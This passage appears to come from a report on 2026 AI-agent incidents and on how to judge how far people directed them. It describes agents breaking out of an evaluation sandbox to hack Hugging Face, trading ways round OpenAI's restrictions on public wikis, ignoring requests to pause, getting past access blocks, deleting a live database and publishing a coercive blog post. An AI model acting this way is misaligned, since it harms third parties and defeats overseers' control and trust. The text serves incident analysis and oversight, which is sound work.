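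A refusal also doesn't warn anyone if nobody reads it. Several agents declined to join the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning, but nobody read these refusals in the transcripts until OpenAI began its investigation.

### Who noticed first in other cases

In three other cases from 2026, the affected organisation, the developer and outsiders noticed in different orders.

| Case | Who noticed first | How the developer's role came to light |
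|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | OpenAI followed up an alert about its own systems |
| Three intrusions by Claude models, from April | Anthropic, in July | Anthropic reread old transcripts |
| German wiki, from May | Probably the site's moderator, who was deleting pages in June | Outside researchers recognised the agents in August |
| Australian government website, June | Apparently OpenAI | OpenAI notified the government |

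OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. Within a day, the company had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about internet access, so Claude's instructions said it had none when it did. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was probably a real company and continued the attack.

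The evidence had been in unread transcripts for up to three months, and finding it took a day once someone decided to look. Reading a random sample wouldn't have been enough, because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. Someone reading 20 random runs each working day would come across one of the six about every four and a half years. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

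Anthropic initially reached two of the three victim organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, but the removal didn't alert Anthropic that its model had made the package. In another incident, a research model concluded that its target was real and stopped the attack on its own. Stopping didn't alert anyone either, so Anthropic learned of the attack only from the review.

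The people who ran the German wiki could also see the effects without knowing the cause. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) describes more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a site for programmers that anyone can change. OpenAI's agents used it to swap answers and ways around the company's restrictions. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) explains that the agents were working on a web research benchmark with supposedly controlled internet access. (The next section explains why the word "rogue" in such headlines needs care.) When the moderator began deleting pages in June, agents created backups and told one another where to find them.

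The wiki's moderator could delete the agents' pages but couldn't stop the agents, and had no way to warn whoever was running them. About half of the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can type such a name into a wiki. A verifiable identifier with a contact address, of the kind Chan and colleagues propose, would have given the moderator someone to tell.

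Outside researchers found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. According to Seetharaman and Satter's sources, OpenAI officials had already known about it for some time and kept it quiet. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story. OpenAI's spokesperson said the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and that the company had disclosed relevant incidents. That may explain why the wiki was missing from the Hugging Face report, but not why OpenAI didn't disclose it separately.

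The delay probably kept other people from looking. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers kept finding more sites that agents had used once the story was out. Reuters later reported at least ten more, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008 and a two-decade-old hobby site about text editing software. Nobody may check sites like these for months, so an affected owner is unlikely to be the first to notice. A developer that discloses an incident quickly gives other developers and site owners a reason to search their own records, as OpenAI's July statement did for Anthropic.

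In the Australian case, OpenAI notified the government about its own agent, apparently on its own initiative. The AI Incident Database describes an agent that was researching public spending on medicines in June and reportedly got past repeated access blocks into nonpublic parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it read files and wrote some to an internal server. Officials know of no personal Medicare information that it accessed. The notification suggests that OpenAI noticed the activity first, although officials could have seen it without recognising an AI agent.

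These four cases can't show how often agents do such things unnoticed, because they include only incidents that somebody found. Anthropic's later work suggests that a first search can miss some. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth incident, from January, that Anthropic didn't find until August.

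## What incident reports mean by "autonomous", "without guidance" and "rogue"

Most people heard about these incidents through headlines about an "autonomous" attacker, agents acting "without guidance" or a model gone "rogue". People use each term to answer several different questions, so two accurate accounts can seem to contradict each other. Five questions cover most of what people mean by these terms.

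| Question | Words that hint at an answer | The July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | "Self-directed", "without input" | OpenAI set a hacking test, and the agents came up with the idea of raiding Hugging Face for answers |
| Who chose the means? | "Rogue", "on its own" | The agents, after prompts that called for complex attacks |
| Who approved the steps? | "Autonomous" | No person |
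| Who was watching? | "Unsupervised", "without guidance" | Nobody was reading the agents' reasoning |
| Who granted the access? | "Escaped", "broke loose" | OpenAI granted some of it, and the agents got the rest through software flaws and exposed passwords |

The answers can differ within a single incident. When Priya's agent emailed her pricing file to the wrong Alex, she had set the goal and approved the step, but the agent had chosen the recipient.

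The question about the goal needs the most care because an agent working toward one goal sets smaller ones along the way. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that people chose the goal, the tools, the computing power and the permissions, though nobody approved each action. But no published record shows anyone at OpenAI suggesting Hugging Face as a target. The agents inferred that it might hold the solutions. Some drifted further from the original goal, and one wrote that they had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

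The agents also had a mix of access they were given and access they gained themselves. In May they built their first message board with a shared password that OpenAI had given them for downloading software, without exploiting any flaw. They did have to exploit a flaw to get online through the same service. On 10 July an agent then found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. "Broke loose" fairly describes how the agents reached the internet, but not how they began talking to each other.

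### How the July descriptions compare

On 16 July Hugging Face described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company didn't yet know which model was involved or who was running it. It had a log of more than 17,000 actions, which came too fast for a person to have plausibly approved each one. "Autonomous" could therefore only describe how the attacker carried out the steps, since a person who ordered the attack and left it running would have produced much the same log. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) interpreted the disclosure as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to "AI-led operations", which was more than the log could establish.

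Five days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote in a post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that it was "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". He added that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. By then he knew that nobody had ordered the attack, so he was now using "autonomously" to describe the choice of target as well as the steps of the attack.

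The headline of Tuquero (2026), *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, is false if taken literally. Tuquero explains in the article that people gave the agents a test to solve and that OpenAI had reduced their guardrails. The article also describes the agents as acting "without human guidance", a vaguer phrase that is true if it means nobody steered them during the attack, but false if guidance includes the task and the prompt.

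A small change in wording can change how much human involvement a report claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote on 22 July that the models had caused problems "without human direction". A nearly identical article the next day, NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, said "with little human direction". "Little" is more accurate, because OpenAI had said that models in the test are prompted to pursue advanced exploitation.

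OpenAI used narrower wording in August, warning that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) similarly says that no human directed the attack. The published evidence supports both statements, as long as readers don't take them to mean that no human directed anything. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* goes too far when it describes the agent as pursuing a goal "it was never told to pursue offensively". The test measured offensive hacking, though OpenAI hadn't told the agents to hack a real company.

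### Whether the agents went rogue

Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes two experts who disagree about the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, thinks the agent cheated but didn't go rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model developed malicious goals of its own.

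Their disagreement about "rogue" is mostly about wording. Both accept that OpenAI set the task, that the agent found an illegitimate way to pursue it, and that malice played no part.

But Woodward also makes a factual claim, that the agent did what it was asked, and the reports published a month later make this hard to defend. In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of test software and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. OpenAI reports that most of them already had the correct flag, having worked out from the public code how to produce it, but believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so many agents kept attacking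 Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. They hadn't done the task as set, and they could have passed without attacking Hugging Face.

Hobbhahn claims that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay". The blocked internet connection is evidence for this, though a technical barrier isn't quite the same as a written rule. One agent described the limits of the task more clearly in its reasoning, writing "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF."

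Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offers a third definition. As Tuquero paraphrases it, agents may go rogue when they take actions that their original instructions didn't explicitly outline. That covers nearly everything an agent does. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight doesn't tell it which website to open first. (Russell may have said something narrower to the reporter.)

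A better example in the article is a man who asked his AI assistant to book a gym class. The assistant booked classes several weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow, and knocked another customer off a waiting list. The trouble was that the gym's rules didn't permit these actions and the other customer would have objected, not that the man had left them out of his instructions. A more useful definition would count an agent as rogue when it does something that the people instructing it, or the owners of the system it acts on, have forbidden or would plainly refuse. Deciding what they "would plainly refuse" still takes judgement, and the definition doesn't settle who is to blame, but it leaves out the flight website and includes the attack on Hugging Face.

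Other differences between the experts are about emphasis. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that switching off safeguards was "a human decision". Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in hacking by a language model. Cools is talking about people setting the conditions for the attack and Shea-Blymyer about the model choosing how to carry it out, so both can be right. Logs of the attack can't show which of the two deserves more attention, so the experts might still disagree about that.

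### Ferguson's claim about audit trails

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, objects to this vocabulary. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he was asked about the OpenAI agent that had got into an Australian government website. He answered that he would keep resisting the idea that agents "break loose" or have "wills and desires of their own", as quoted in Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026). He said that in a lot of cases AI companies had announced that agents escaped their control, but the audit trails showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

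An audit trail is a log that shows who did what, so the claim is testable. Published accounts of four cases give different results.

| Case | What people asked for | What the agent did | Had anyone told it to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Attacks on targets in a supposed simulation | Attacked real organisations | Partly: the instructions were wrong about what was real |
| Hugging Face | Attacks on test software | Attacked another company | No, though the task was hacking |
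| Australian government website | Research on medicines spending | Reportedly got past access blocks | No, on the published account |
| PocketOS | A routine job on a test system | Deleted the live database | No |

Ferguson's description fits the Anthropic case best. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the prompt described the exercise as a simulation. One model, though, carried on after working out that its target was probably real. The description fits the Australian case badly, although Ferguson had been asked about that case. Anthropic has also disclosed a case that contradicts the description, in which agents submitted a federal form after being told not to.

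Ferguson said "a lot of" cases, so a few counterexamples don't refute him, and he may have seen unpublished records. If he means that people started the agents and gave them tasks, he is right about every case in the table, and the companies don't deny it. But if he means that people ordered the harmful acts, his claim conflicts with the Hugging Face records. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope", and called this "arguably unauthorized". An agent's stated reasoning can be unreliable, but here it matches OpenAI's description of the task, which named test software as the target.

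His argument would be stronger if he said that people created the conditions for the incident. Afterward, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could drop more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt. OpenAI's choice of setup therefore mattered a great deal, even though nobody ordered an attack. The hammer comparison leaves out that a model, unlike a hammer, can choose another target when its first attempt fails.

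### Who gains from which word

Whether a report says "no human directed it" or "it did as it was told" could matter in court. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes Senate testimony by Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown. Ohm agreed that agents don't act independently of their creators, but warned that hacking laws are a poor fit for them. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to break into test software, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that they intended a break-in at Hugging Face. Saying that "no human directed" the attack is therefore close to a legal defence.

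It is a much weaker defence against the FTC, which generally doesn't have to prove that a company meant to hurt anyone. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports an industry-wide investigation into how AI labs' technology may endanger consumers. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs that show who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits were enforced. But no rule, statute or court decision backs Ferguson's remarks, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*.

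Ferguson has also taken a narrower position than his hammer comparison suggests. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a provider isn't liable merely because customers could misuse its product, unless it knows or has reason to know that they will. That reasoning could protect a model developer whose customer runs an agent carelessly. It would give OpenAI less protection for what happened in July, because OpenAI built the models, ran the test and gave the agents their first credentials.

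California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk includes certain cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A company that calls its agent "unsupervised" may therefore be conceding that part of the definition is met.

Companies can gain from dramatic language in two ways. Cools thinks that describing the agent as acting alone deflects some of the blame from OpenAI. SANS Internet Storm Center suspected a different motive in July, warning that such disclosures "double as capability marketing" and that readers should treat them as marketing until someone corroborated them. Both could be true, since a story about a model too clever to contain makes the model look impressive and excuses the people who were meant to contain it.

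OpenAI deserves some credit for not using the word "rogue" in its July statement, despite NPR's headline, and for disclosing that it had reduced the models' safeguards. METR's investigation has since corroborated much of what the agents did. The suspicion is still healthy for the next disclosure, particularly if the only evidence comes from the company that sells the model.

Readers who take "rogue" literally may also worry about the wrong thing. A commenter under Hugging Face's disclosure called it the plot of *Terminator 2*. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Tuquero that agents go rogue for various reasons, "but sentience is not one of them", and that debating it distracts from practical fixes. Saying that the agents simply followed orders can also mislead, because readers might conclude that better orders would have been enough. The PocketOS agent had a written rule against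 destructive commands and deleted the database anyway.

### For and against human-like language

Treating an agent as if it had beliefs and goals is sometimes the best way to predict what it will do, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Someone who thought of OpenAI's agents as wanting to get online would have expected them to look for another way after the company's repairs in early July, as they did. In this case, describing the agents in human terms would have led to a better decision than describing them in technical terms.

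"You don't have to anthropomorphize it," the AI researcher Gary Marcus said in an interview with Brangham and Norris, but everyday vocabulary makes it hard not to. A sentence that described text prediction and tool calls instead of saying "the agent looked for the answers" would be accurate but clumsy and hard to read.

But human-like language easily suggests more than the evidence supports. Shea-Blymyer told NPR that the agent thought, "we'll go to the teacher's house", and planned to steal the answer key. This analogy describes one agent with one plan, but there were hundreds of agents, and OpenAI describes agents that got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. The analogy also leaves out the staff who investigated an alert in June and let the test continue.

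Some experimental evidence suggests that such wording affects blame. In a 2020 study of AI-generated art, Ziv Epstein and colleagues found that describing the AI as an agent instead of a tool changed how people divided responsibility among those involved. The study used short written scenarios about art rather than hacking, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for news about a real incident.

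Verbs such as "search", "choose" and "try" seem worth keeping, because they describe behaviour that anyone can check in a log. "Rebelled" and "wanted revenge" can't be checked this way. "Rogue" is usable only if it is defined. Reports should also include what people did, so a fair headline for July might have been "OpenAI agents, told to hack test software and left unwatched, broke into another company".

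### Autonomy in incident databases and driving rules

Organisations that track AI incidents have tried to replace loose words with fixed categories. One taxonomy in the AI Incident Database, written by the Georgetown centre where Shea-Blymyer works, has three levels of autonomy. At the highest, the system operates with no human oversight at the time. At the middle level, a person watches and can override it. At the lowest, the system makes suggestions and a person decides whether to follow them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses four levels in its work on classifying AI and reporting incidents. It distinguishes systems that act only if a person agrees from those that act unless a person objects, and adds a level for systems that can't act on their own output.

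Both scales cover approval and monitoring reasonably well, but they don't record who set the goal, chose the means or granted the access. A spam filter that deletes messages without asking would get the top rating on both scales, and so would the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A database search for "high autonomy" would return both.

The car industry's main standard on driving automation, SAE J3016, goes further and advises against using "autonomous" at all, because some people use it for every level of automation and others only for the highest. The standard also says that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and its users' commands, and that the word can hide a vehicle's dependence on outside communication. The same objections apply to AI agents. The standard can do without the word because its levels specify whether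 the person or the system steers, watches the road and takes over when something fails. Scales for AI agents can't yet replace the word in this way, because the same number means different things on different scales.

Under an order that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration first issued in 2021, manufacturers must report certain crashes if an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was engaged at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. They don't have to decide whether the car was "autonomous" or whether the automation was at fault.

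The rule includes the 30 seconds before impact because a system that handed control back just before a collision wouldn't otherwise count. The agency examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit stopped emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, and found that Autopilot had given up control, on average, less than a second before impact. However, the rule establishes only that the automation was involved, and manufacturers whose cars transmit more data will learn of more crashes.

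### A similar rule for AI agents

The first test under an equivalent rule would be whether an AI agent had acted on the affected system, or started a program that did, between receiving its task and the harm. A 30-second window wouldn't work, because an attack can last for days and a program that an agent starts can do damage long after the agent has finished. The rule would still need some cut-off, because agents now write so much software that almost any outage might otherwise qualify. It would also need a threshold for harm, such as permanent loss of data or entry into someone else's system, to keep trivial incidents from being reported to regulators.

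The report could then ask the five questions as matters of fact. The PocketOS deletion and Priya's email would produce very different answers.

| What the form would ask | PocketOS | Priya's email |
|---|---|---|
| What task did a person give the agent? | A routine job on a test system | "Send Alex the pricing file for the Hartwell bid" |
| Who chose the harmful action? | The agent | The agent chose the recipient |
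| When did a person last approve something, and what did they see? | Nobody confirmed the deletion | One second before, a prompt that said "Alex M." |
| Who was watching? | The founder noticed within ten minutes | A monitor raised an alert that nobody opened for over an hour and a half |
| Whose credential did the agent use? | A company token created for managing web domains | The mail connection that Tom set up |

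Priya's case shows why the rule shouldn't exempt actions that a person approved. She clicked to approve the message one second before the mail service accepted it, so a company could report the incident as human error. That would hide the agent's part, just as a last-second handover could hide Autopilot's.

The form would also need an "unknown" option. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have reported that an agent was involved and which credentials it had used, but not who had set the task or whether anyone was watching. Only OpenAI knew those things, so whoever runs the agent should have the main duty to report, and whoever it harms should file a shorter report.

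## How to check how far people directed an agent

An incident form can include a question about who chose the harmful action, but someone has to investigate to answer it. The first account usually comes from a company or operator with a reason to overstate or understate the agent's role. Checking that account takes six steps, which are all easier if the deployer kept good logs.

### From the instructions to a finding

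A reviewer starts with the instructions and settings in force when the agent acted: the task, the system instructions, any file the agent reads as standing orders, and the approval setting. The current versions are less reliable evidence, partly because some agents can edit their own. If another agent gave the instruction, the reviewer traces it back until they reach a person or find that it didn't come from one. On the message board behind the Hugging Face break-in, a single coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to that agent, directly or through other agents, and no person had written those instructions.

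The next step is to put the human inputs and the agent's actions on one timeline. Human inputs include messages, approvals, refusals, restarts and edits to the agent's files. The reviewer can then check how long before the harmful action the last input came and what the person knew at that point. Someone who says "carry on" just after reading the agent's plan is directing the agent, which is hardly true of someone who has read nothing.

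If the log lacks times, an investigator may be able to estimate them. METR looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for instance by running the date command, and assumed the steps between those moments were evenly spaced. This is accurate enough to order events hours apart, but probably not to show whether an approval came just before or just after an action.

The third step is to list what the agent could access and mark which access someone granted and which the agent obtained itself. Someone who gives an agent an administrator's password has made an important decision about what it can do, even if they never mention the password again.

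The next step is to find out who could have stopped the agent, when they learned enough to do so, and whether the off-switch worked. Someone who sees the problem and lets the agent run has made a decision that does not show up in a count of messages. OpenAI's responders made such a decision on 27 June, when they let the test continue.

The fifth step is to check whether a person acted in the agent's name. Anyone with an agent's password can post as the agent, so each public action should match a tool call in the agent's log. When METR checked 100 random board messages this way, it traced 99 to agents in its collection or to scripts those agents had written, though for six of the 99 it couldn't find the exact action. With one message unexplained, people could plausibly have written up to about 5% of the board's messages.

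The last step is to write the finding as several short statements, each with its own degree of confidence. For Priya's misdirected email, the finding might be that the agent chose the recipient, Priya approved the message, and she probably didn't notice who would get it. This is much more useful than "a human was in the loop", which would also be true.

### The unit of counting decides the answer

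Suppose an agent moves a company's customer records to a new database. It makes 2,000 tool calls, and the employee in charge sends it 12 messages. An investigator later lists eight consequential decisions. The employee made five: which records to move, when to start, whether to allow access to live data, whether to accept the plan, and whether to continue after a failed test. The agent made the other three, deciding to merge records that looked like duplicates, skip a backup, and delete the old tables. The run took ten hours, and the employee spent half an hour on it.

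| What the investigator counts | Agent | Person | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 2,000 tool calls | 12 messages | 99.4% |
| Time | 10 hours | 30 minutes | 95% |
| Consequential decisions | 3 | 5 | 37.5% |

A headline could truthfully say that AI did over 99% of the work, or that a person made most of the decisions.

The count of actions is precise but is a poor measure of direction. If the agent had opened files one at a time instead of in batches, it might have made 4,000 calls without deciding anything more. Counting decisions measures direction better, but it depends on judgement. If someone treated the employee's first four choices as a single decision to go ahead, they would credit the employee with two decisions and the agent with 60% of the total. An investigator should therefore publish the list of decisions along with the ratio, and ideally have a second person make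 their own list without seeing the first.

Even a good ratio can distract from the decision that caused the damage. If the company lost its records because there was no backup, it matters most that the agent chose not to make one.

### An espionage campaign "80 to 90%" run by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The full report says the AI did 80 to 90% of "tactical" work. Anthropic's shorter web summary says it did 80 to 90% "of the campaign", with perhaps four to six critical decision points for people in each campaign. These claims differ because people chose the targets, which is part of a campaign but isn't tactical work.

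People also approved the move from scouting a target to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to get further in, and the final choice of what data to take. Claude made many decisions too, including which weaknesses to exploit and which stolen data looked valuable. But people could easily have made more of the consequential decisions than Claude did.

The full report gives times for two parts of an attack. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. If the longer runs also took more of the operator's time, people accounted for about 3 to 5% of the working time. Anthropic puts their share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", a term it doesn't define. The difference might be setting up, checking results, or something else.

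Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the framework that ran Claude, and that people had built it. A person also had to review Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude could test them. Klein thought the same work would have taken about ten people without Claude, but called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

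Anthropic worked out the 80 to 90% figure from the tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (The web summary first said thousands per second, and the company corrected it the next day.) Nobody can type that fast, so the rate is good evidence that people weren't issuing each command. It doesn't show how much people directed the agent between bursts.

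According to CyberScoop, the usage logs show that the group worked mostly from nine to six, never at weekends, and apparently not at all on one Chinese holiday. Klein cited this as a sign of who the attackers were. It also suggests that the system needed its operators, since an attack that could run itself could have continued overnight.

Critics mostly objected to how little evidence Anthropic published. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations look for the same attacker. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without them, defenders can't tell whether they were victims. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Publishing them would have helped confirm the break-ins, but a list of the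 attackers' servers wouldn't show who was directing Claude.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber security agency CISA, raised the more relevant objection that outsiders still didn't know how often people had to intervene, where the model made things up, or how reliable its work was. Anthropic says that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that didn't work. A count of its actions therefore includes some that achieved nothing, and people had to find out which. The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". That accusation concerns Anthropic's motives and doesn't help to establish what people did and what Claude did.

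The published evidence suggests that people chose the targets and approved the main escalations, and that Claude carried out most of the technical steps. How often people corrected Claude is unknown outside Anthropic. A timeline of one break-in, showing the operators' prompts and approvals alongside Claude's actions, would answer much of Easterly's question without identifying the victim. It would still omit anything the attackers did without Claude, which Anthropic can't see.

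### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, as a volunteer. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request because it came from an AI agent. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). It called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's email.

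For *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* (2026), Shambaugh collected the account's public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that period. He also asked whoever ran the agent to come forward and prove their role by sending him a unique key, then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This tests who controls an account, but it can't show what they told the agent to do.

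The operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026) gives the operator's account of a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, and said their only response to the complaints that followed was "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six more days.

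Shambaugh considers three explanations and puts odds on each.

| Explanation | His odds | Some of the evidence for it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval | 75% | It did the research and writing too fast for a person, and later apologised | The harness's log |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days, and could have sent a message at any time | The operator's messages |
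| A person posed as an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before | A match between the posts and the agent's tool calls |

The 59-hour run is evidence against a person posing as the agent, but not against a person telling the agent what to do. Suppose someone starts by thinking all three explanations equally likely. An unbroken run this long might be 90% likely if an agent was working, with or without orders, and 5% likely if a person was typing. The chance that a person was posing as the agent then falls from 33% to about 3%. The other two explanations rise to about 49% each, so the run doesn't help decide between them. Someone could have told the agent to "hit back at him" in a single message that left no trace on GitHub.

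The main evidence for telling those two explanations apart is the operator's word, and Shambaugh notes that the operator has a reason to play down their part. One line of the operator's account reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The denials before and after it make a missing "not" by far the most likely explanation, but an investigator with the messages wouldn't need to guess. The agent's own comments are no more reliable. In one, it said both that its operator had given it guidance after the incident and that it had deployed itself.

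The agent's tone may come from its instruction file, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down". The file also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator couldn't say when some of the lines had appeared. A saved history of the file would show whether a person wrote those lines. The agent and the operator published matching versions of the file, but that is weak corroboration because the operator could post to the agent's blog.

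Anyone trying to prevent the next case needs to know whether the operator ordered the attack. If so, the remedy is to make operators traceable, and if nobody ordered it, holding the agent's posts for review would have stopped it. Shambaugh thinks the exact answer doesn't matter much, which is fair for the target of the attack, since easy, untraceable harassment is a threat either way. Even by the operator's own account, a person chose to let the agent publish posts nobody had reviewed and kept it running after the harm was clear.

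Accounts of the case soon left out this uncertainty. Shambaugh opens his own posts by saying without qualification that the agent acted "autonomously", and gives the 75% estimate only further down. By the summer, Anthropic (2026) was citing the case as a warning sign, in which an "autonomous" agent published the piece to coerce the maintainer. That description may well be right, but it omits that Shambaugh, the main witness, allowed a one-in-four chance that the agent had not acted autonomously.

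### Posting times on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. In early 2026, it drew press coverage worldwide when agents on it appeared to discuss their own consciousness, start religions and declare hostility to humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) concludes that people were responsible for the great majority of these viral stories.

Li had no access to the agents' instructions and relied largely on the timing of their posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals with a "heartbeat", so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while one prompted by a person should post less regularly. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 30, 30, 60, 30, 30 and 60 minutes give 0.35. Gaps of 5, 5, 10, 10, 10 and 200 minutes have the same average but give 1.8. *The Moltbook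 Illusion* treats anything below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous scheduling.

The study covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over 14 days. It classified 15.3% of the active agents as autonomous. Greyling, who surveyed the early research on Moltbook, reports that the study classified another 54.8% as human-influenced, which leaves about 30% in neither group. He also reports that the study traced no viral phenomenon to a clearly autonomous agent.

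The 15.3% figure probably underestimates the share of agents that nobody was steering. Suppose an agent wakes every half hour and each time has the same chance, q, of finding something worth posting. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − q), which is below the 0.5 cutoff only if q is above 0.75. An agent that posts at half its wake-ups scores 0.71, so it isn't counted even if nobody is steering it. Agents that mostly reply to people also tend to post when those people are active. When Shambaugh plotted MJ Rathbun's activity by time of day, the pattern reflected when Americans were online.

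Timing can also make a directed agent look autonomous. If an owner writes "found a religion and recruit followers" in an agent's instruction file and never touches it again, the agent will preach on schedule and count as autonomous, even though a person chose what it does. Outsiders can steer agents too. In under a week, security researchers at Zenity Labs posted content on Moltbook that got more than 1,000 agents' machines in over 70 countries to contact them, using only the site's intended features. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* explains that agents read and acted on untrusted posts every 30 minutes. An agent influenced this way keeps its regular schedule, so its timing doesn't reveal the influence.

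The study gives good reason to doubt that the most famous posts came from agents acting alone, though it is much weaker evidence of what any particular owner asked for. The instruction files and the owners' messages would settle that, but outsiders can't see them.

Shambaugh, apparently citing the same research, wrote that an estimated 54% of Moltbook activity came from "humans masquerading as bots". But the 54.8% is a share of agents, not activity, and a person who influences an agent isn't necessarily pretending to be one. Shambaugh did add that it was unclear whether the number reflected people prompting their agents. He used it as evidence that a person might have posed as MJ Rathbun, so the misreading slightly affected his estimate of how likely that was.

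### Six days at OpenAI

Outside investigators can get much closer to the records if the developer lets them in. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let in two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and took no payment apart from the free computing credits.

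OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. That period left out the agents' first message boards in May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigation had seven questions to answer, on matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had and how they reasoned. OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour had arisen in training were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

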